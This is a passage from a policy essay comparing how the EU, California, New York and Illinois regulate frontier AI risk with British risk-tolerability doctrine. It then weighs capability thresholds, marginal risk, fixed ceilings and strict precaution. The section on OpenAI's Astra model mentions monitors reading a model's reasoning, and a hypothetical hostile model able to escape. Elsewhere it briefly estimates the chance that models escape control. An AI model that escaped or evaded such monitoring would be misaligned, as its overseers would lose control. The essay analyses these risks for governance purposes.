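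| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | The developer, subject to challenge by the Commission | Nobody |
| California, SB 53 | In force January 2026 | The developer | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force January 2027 | The developer | Nobody |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force January 2027, audits from 2028 | The developer | Nobody |

The European rules go furthest. The AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary European Commission code published in July 2025 sets out a way to comply. Measure 4.1 of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company that signs to explain and justify how it will decide whether a model's risks are "acceptable". The word here covers much of what HSE would call tolerable. For the main risks, the company must define measurable tiers based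 on what a model can do, and it must leave a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards fail. Measure 4.2 allows the company to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers still choose the level of risk but must do so in advance. A company therefore cannot quietly relax its standard when a release is due. Outsiders may find it hard to check whether it has, though, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only in limited circumstances.

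The company must also send the Commission's AI Office a detailed justification for going ahead. The deadline is the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if the company has sent an interim report. Officials may therefore receive the full report after people have started using the model.

If the justification is poor, the European Commission can now act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model, require safeguards and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, although it says it prefers to start with technical discussions. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees these models as small and reports a recommendation that it grow to at least 160 staff by 2030. Even so, an official outside the company can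 now overrule the developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable, which nobody could do under the Seoul commitments.

The American laws are mainly about disclosure. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), developers must disclose more about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and must report certain safety incidents. According to CalMatters's summary of the bill, a large developer must write, implement and publish its own framework. Each company still decides what its limits should be, but must now make them public.

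New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish a framework and comply with it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the act also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. This could be important if the office uses that power to specify what an adequate framework must contain.

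Illinois added outside inspection when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that large developers will need an independent audit every year, starting in January 2028 at the earliest. The law has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing their reports. But the auditors will check compliance, so a company that kept to a framework tolerating far too much risk could still pass.

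Outside assessors also work with developers before a release. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage. Under the European Commission's code, a company must pass on any reports from its independent evaluators, explain why it chose them and describe the access they had. If it used none, it must justify that. Such assessors can examine evidence that the public never sees, and a critical report might embarrass a company into delaying a release. But they cannot refuse permission for the release, and the developer usually chooses them.

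### Does British law also trust the duty holder?

Developers can reply that Britain leaves the first judgement to the duty holder too. A nuclear operator writes its own safety case, chooses its precautions and remains responsible for the plant. Most British businesses need no safety licence. Operators of other major industrial hazards assess their own risks and submit the results to HSE, which can require more precautions. The European arrangement for AI is fairly similar.

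This is a good answer to the objection that self-assessment is improper in itself, since developers know their models better than any official does. But British law lets the duty holder work out how to control a risk, not decide how much risk the public should tolerate. A nuclear operator has to show that its plant meets limits that HSE published, debated and revised, while an AI developer only has to show that its model meets limits the developer wrote.

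The power to refuse a licence also changes what happens when the evidence is poor. A nuclear plant stays shut, at the operator's expense, until its safety case convinces the inspectors. European officials who are not convinced by a developer's report can ask for more information, but people may already be using the model by then. That may be good enough for harms that build up slowly, because the Commission can step in before they become severe, but not for a model that could cause a catastrophe soon after release, or for an open model, whose copies nobody can recall.

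### People outside every electorate

A government could copy the British system of inquiries, licences and ministers answerable to Parliament and still give most of the people at risk no say. The Sizewell and Hinkley Point inquiries worked reasonably well because most of the people exposed lived in the country making the decision. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois together have about 520 million people, or roughly 1 in 15 of those at risk from a global catastrophe.

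Their rules may still protect people elsewhere. CSET points out that training a frontier model costs so much that developers are unlikely to build separate versions for different jurisdictions, so a safeguard that Europe requires may reach users in Nigeria or Bangladesh. But if Europe decides that a risk is acceptable, Nigerians and Bangladeshis will be exposed to it too, without having had a vote.

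International work has concentrated on measuring risk. Christoph describes a network that is developing shared methods for evaluating models, and whose members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Its members could agree on how dangerous a model is and still disagree about whether to allow it. Khlaaf and Myers West want global efforts to create bodies in which civil society, legislatures and courts agree on tolerable levels of risk, and they expect that this could take years or decades. Until then, any government that licenses a model with a credible risk of causing extinction will accept that risk on behalf of billions of people who cannot vote that government out of office.

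## Do the alternatives avoid the same objections?

The four alternatives to the tolerability-of-risk doctrine considered here still require somebody to judge how much risk is too much. They may seem to avoid that question, which would be an advantage if no government can accept a global risk on everyone's behalf. Developers already set capability thresholds and compare a new model's risk with the risk from existing models. Some of their critics would prefer a fixed limit on the probability of disaster, copied from a mature industry, or a ban on development until somebody has shown that it is safe. Most of these rules handle at least one of the four objections better than the doctrine does.

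### Capability thresholds

A developer that uses capability thresholds decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous. It tests each model for those abilities and, if it finds any, adds safeguards or stops.

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra is a recent example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability before releasing it. A "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

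On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, based on early tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and had monitors read the model's reasoning for signs of risky actions. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model.

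OpenAI did all this without estimating how often Astra would cause a disaster, so the lack of an accident record did not delay it. It also did not wait for proof that the model was dangerous. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it knew whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. When the evidence is poor, acting this way is more useful than estimating a probability that nobody believes.

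But the developer still judges risk when it chooses the threshold, and again when it decides it has "sufficiently" reduced the danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* objects that capability thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible and often leave out what affects its likelihood, such as who might attack and with what means. This makes it hard to work out how strong the safeguards should be. Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. The definition of "Critical" doesn't show whether 20% is enough or whether the overhead should be 40%, while ALARP at least provides a way to argue about it.

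Developers also respond to a crossed threshold in different ways. Meta mainly withholds the model or stops work on it, while Anthropic and OpenAI require particular safeguards at each level. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies differ in how often they test and how much room they leave between a test result and the threshold. They also differ in whether their last resort is to pause development or to delete the model.

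Thresholds suit a changing hazard fairly well, because a developer can test every new model against the same description. But the description can go out of date. Constantin reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, less than two weeks after announcing that Astra might be Critical. The new version may well be stricter, but a company that can rewrite its rule just as a model reaches the limit is not tightly bound by it.

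Capability thresholds avoid the problem with limits on risk per person, because they don't refer to individuals. But developers usually apply thresholds to one danger at a time, and *Open Problems* notes that they seldom explain how to combine the results. A model could pass all three tests by falling just short of the thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and acting autonomously, although the three capabilities together might be more dangerous than any one alone.

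A threshold helps with irreversible harm only if the developer tests early enough. OpenAI was already running Astra internally when it discovered that the model might be Critical. If Astra had been both hostile and able to escape, the discovery could have come too late.

### Marginal risk

A developer can avoid estimating the total risk from AI by asking how much its own model adds. This "marginal risk" is easier to measure. Researchers can give the same task to two groups of people, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and compare how well they do.

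The answer depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers do not consistently specify which one they use.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies referred, openly or by implication, to the risk from competitors' models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective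 than the competitor.

Under Meta's looser version, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this test could put two equally dangerous models below the threshold once both were available, because an attacker denied one could use the other.

Every developer can therefore pass while the total risk grows. Suppose a release is acceptable if it adds no more than 10% to the existing risk, and ten companies each release two models a year. If all 20 releases add exactly 10%, the risk at the end of the year is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times what it was at the start. A company with a model that would add 30% could also pass by releasing it in three smaller steps.

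This is the "boiling frog" effect that *Open Problems* describes. It is worse when companies compare themselves with each other, because they can all feel safe while the overall danger rises. A fixed baseline would prevent it. If every company measured total risk against the level at the start of the year, the second release would exceed the 10% limit, because two 10% increases compound to 21%.

Comparison with existing systems can also improve safety. European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art, so each improvement raises the standard for the next system. Comparison with the least careful AI developer lowers the standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

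The developers' best defence is that an expensive safeguard achieves little if criminals can get the same help from another model. Williams and colleagues reply that this assumes criminals know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely.

The defence does not work for accidents, which become more common as more people use poorly protected models. It is also weak for loss of control, because if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

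Williams and colleagues compare the developers to the owners of five asbestos mines where one worker has worked at each. Exposure at any two of the mines would have caused the worker's disease, so each owner can truthfully say that its precautions would have made no difference. Some courts would still hold all five liable.

Marginal risk is useful as a measurement but poor as a rule for deciding what to accept. It partly avoids the objection about the missing accident record, since a comparison requires less evidence than an absolute estimate. It handles the other objections badly, because the baseline changes with the hazard and the rule sets no limit on the total danger to everyone.

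### Fixed ceilings from other industries

A fixed ceiling would provide that point. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a 2026 compilation of safety standards, lists limits and targets from many fields, including these:

| Field | Event | Highest permitted chance |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that normally destroys the aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear power | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 per year |
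| European buildings such as concert halls | Structural failure | 1 in 10 million per year |
| Industrial safety functions, strictest level | Failure when needed | 1 in 10,000 |

Two of these figures match other accounts. *Open Problems* gives the same aviation limit and traces it to a 1988 US Federal Aviation Administration document. Khlaaf and Myers West give the same figure for industrial safety functions.

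According to the compilation, many people are too comfortable with chances of human extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives. The table supports that complaint. A 1% chance of extinction would be a thousand times the permitted annual chance of a large radioactive release from an American reactor, and extinction would kill far more people.

But a ceiling is useful only if somebody can estimate whether a system is below it. Aircraft designers can't directly test for a limit of 1 in a billion per hour, because that would take about 3 billion hours of flight without a failure, or 340,000 years. Like nuclear engineers, they instead combine the known failure rates of parts. AI developers can't do that for a catastrophe, so a borrowed ceiling requires estimates they don't have. The compilation's author recognises this problem and does not want regulators to ask for "fake low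 probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

A borrowed ceiling may also be set in a unit that doesn't suit AI. If one copy of a model had a 1 in a billion chance of causing a global catastrophe in each hour of use, its yearly risk would be about 1 in 114,000. If 100,000 copies ran all year and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 58%. Aviation can use an hourly limit for each aircraft because one crash doesn't destroy the rest of the fleet. For AI, the ceiling would have to cover all copies of all models together.

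Other industries have ceilings on total risk. American rules for space launches, for example, limit both the total risk to the public and the risk to the individual most in danger. A ceiling can therefore deal with the problem of everyone being exposed at once, but someone would have to choose a suitable number, because standards for an aircraft or a concert hall don't provide one for 8 billion people.

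A ceiling works best against irreversible harm, because a developer cannot justify exceeding it by pointing to large benefits. HSE's upper limit works in the same way. The compilation and the US Bureau of Reclamation's dam-safety guidelines both call for ALARP as well as a ceiling, and the guidelines now apply ALARP at every level of risk. Adopting only the ceiling would mean relying on the part of the doctrine that depends most on good estimates.

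### No development until safety is shown

Strict precaution would prohibit anyone from developing a more capable model until they had shown that it would be safe. HSE's precautionary approach is milder because it applies only when there is good reason to expect serious harm.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". A strict precautionary rule would go further and require them before a run could continue.

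The case for such a rule is strongest when a mistake could be permanent. A developer can release a safe model later if a regulator wrongly holds it back, but nobody can correct the error if the regulator permits a model that kills everyone. The rule would also give developers a strong reason to pay for safety research, because they could no longer build the next model before the research succeeded. Since nobody would have to prove that a catastrophe was likely, the lack of an accident record would count against the developer instead of the regulator.

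Supporters can add that humanity has no urgent need to take the risk. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* finds no looming threat to human existence that only superintelligence could prevent. If that is right, most of AI's benefits would still be available after a delay, though not to people who died in the meantime.

The main harm from a delay is the deaths that AI would have prevented. If AI would prevent 1 million deaths a year, a one-year delay would have to cut extinction risk by at least 1 in 8,000 to be justified, a ten-year delay by 1 in 800, and an 80-year delay by 1 percentage point. Someone who thought the total risk was below 1% could not justify an 80-year delay on this basis, although counting future generations could change the answer.

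Delay could also leave people less safe from existing dangers. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers use them. If only careful developers or countries obeyed the rule, defenders might wait for tools that attackers already had. This is a reason to make the rule international, but also to doubt that one country could apply it well alone.

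The harder problem is deciding what proof would suffice. Neither a nuclear operator nor an AI developer could prove that an accident is impossible, so the ban would be permanent if regulators demanded certainty. If they accepted less, they would have to decide how much doubt to tolerate, and the rule would still need a standard of tolerability.

For weaker models, it might be enough to show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. For stronger ones, OpenAI accepts that it will be difficult to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

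Some of the evidence may also be impossible to collect without building the model. A regulator could partly solve this by giving permission in stages, much as in nuclear licensing, and requiring stronger evidence before each increase in scale or access. This would preserve much of the benefit of precaution without requiring a complete theory of AI safety at the start.

### Setting thresholds with limited data

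Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, try to make thresholds workable before the evidence is good. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. Their proposal borrows from most of the other approaches.

Raman and colleagues would begin restricting a model when it produced a "substantial" increase in danger, without waiting for a severe one. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model would cross the limit if it gave substantially more help than sources such as scientific papers, technical manuals and internet archives. This measures marginal risk, but the baseline does not rise every time a competitor releases a model. Raman and colleagues also reject the idea that a developer may release an open model because its earlier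 one was nearly as dangerous.

They also want a margin of safety. For an open model, they suggest setting a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert, since the developer cannot withdraw the model later. Some thresholds should be set as if the model had no safeguards, because users can often get round them or remove them by further training.

The margin can allow for uncertainty in the tests. Suppose the limit is a 20-point increase in people's success at a dangerous task, and a study finds an increase of 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 22. If the developer looked only at the average, the model would pass. Under the stricter of two methods that Raman and colleagues describe, the upper end of the interval has to be below the limit, so the developer would need a larger study. Four times as many participants would make the interval about half as wide, so if the average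 stayed at 12, the interval would run from about 7 to 17 and the model would pass.

Raman and colleagues do not want every detectable increase to count as intolerable, because that would discourage developers from running sensitive tests. They would treat small increases as a warning to investigate further. They also suggest setting strict limits earlier where defences are slow and expensive, as they are against biological weapons, than where defenders can repair software quickly.

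They think no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. They propose that regulators decide how much harm is acceptable, with advice from a wide range of people, and that developers show their models stay within those limits.

These recommendations deal with the shortage of data better than a borrowed probability does. They still require judgement, since Raman and colleagues define "substantial" only as something greater than detectable. But two groups of experts could probably agree more easily on whether a model gives substantial help with a weapon than on whether it has a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe.

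### What experts think of thresholds

Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts about many of these choices in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The researchers came from institutions including Oxford and the OECD. Of the 379 experts they invited, 166 took part, though not all answered every question. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

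| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Some level of risk should count as unacceptable | 1.25 |
| The lack of reliable risk estimates makes risk thresholds difficult to use | 1.23 |
| Some level of risk should count as broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between those levels, developers should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
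| Risk thresholds from other industries may not apply to AI | 0.82 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on those of other industries | 0.61 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts thus supported each part of the doctrine's triangle, including ALARP in the middle. But when Schuett and colleagues asked whether there should be two tiers of risk threshold, the average response was 0.02, almost exactly neutral. Some respondents may have wanted more than two tiers, an idea that got mild support at 0.50.

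They were also neutral (0.00) about a strict rule against deploying any system that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because they distrusted the estimates. But they favoured pausing development when a model crosses a capability threshold and the developer lacks adequate safeguards (0.83).

People in the private sector were slightly against basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while everyone else was moderately in favour (0.70). The difference matters because a capability threshold that isn't based on a stated level of risk gives the developer more freedom to decide what is safe enough.

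Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea in the first place, and they acknowledge that their questions may have suggested that they were. The survey is therefore better evidence about which thresholds experts prefer than about whether thresholds are better than strict precaution. On the four objections, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Alternative | No accident record | Changing hazard | Everyone exposed at once | Irreversible harm |
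|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Mostly avoided, but somebody must judge how dangerous each ability is | Mostly avoided if developers test often | Partly avoided, but with no limit on total risk | Avoided only if tests come early enough |
| Marginal risk | Partly avoided, since a comparison needs less evidence | Not avoided if the baseline keeps rising | Not avoided, since the total can grow | Not avoided, since there is no stopping point |
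| Fixed ceiling | Not avoided, since it needs the missing estimates | Partly avoided, but estimates go out of date | Avoided if the ceiling covers total risk | Mostly avoided, since benefits cannot justify exceeding it |
| Strict precaution | Partly avoided, but somebody must decide what counts as proof | Avoided if each new model needs new proof | Avoided if every country takes part | Mostly avoided, but deaths during a delay are also irreversible |
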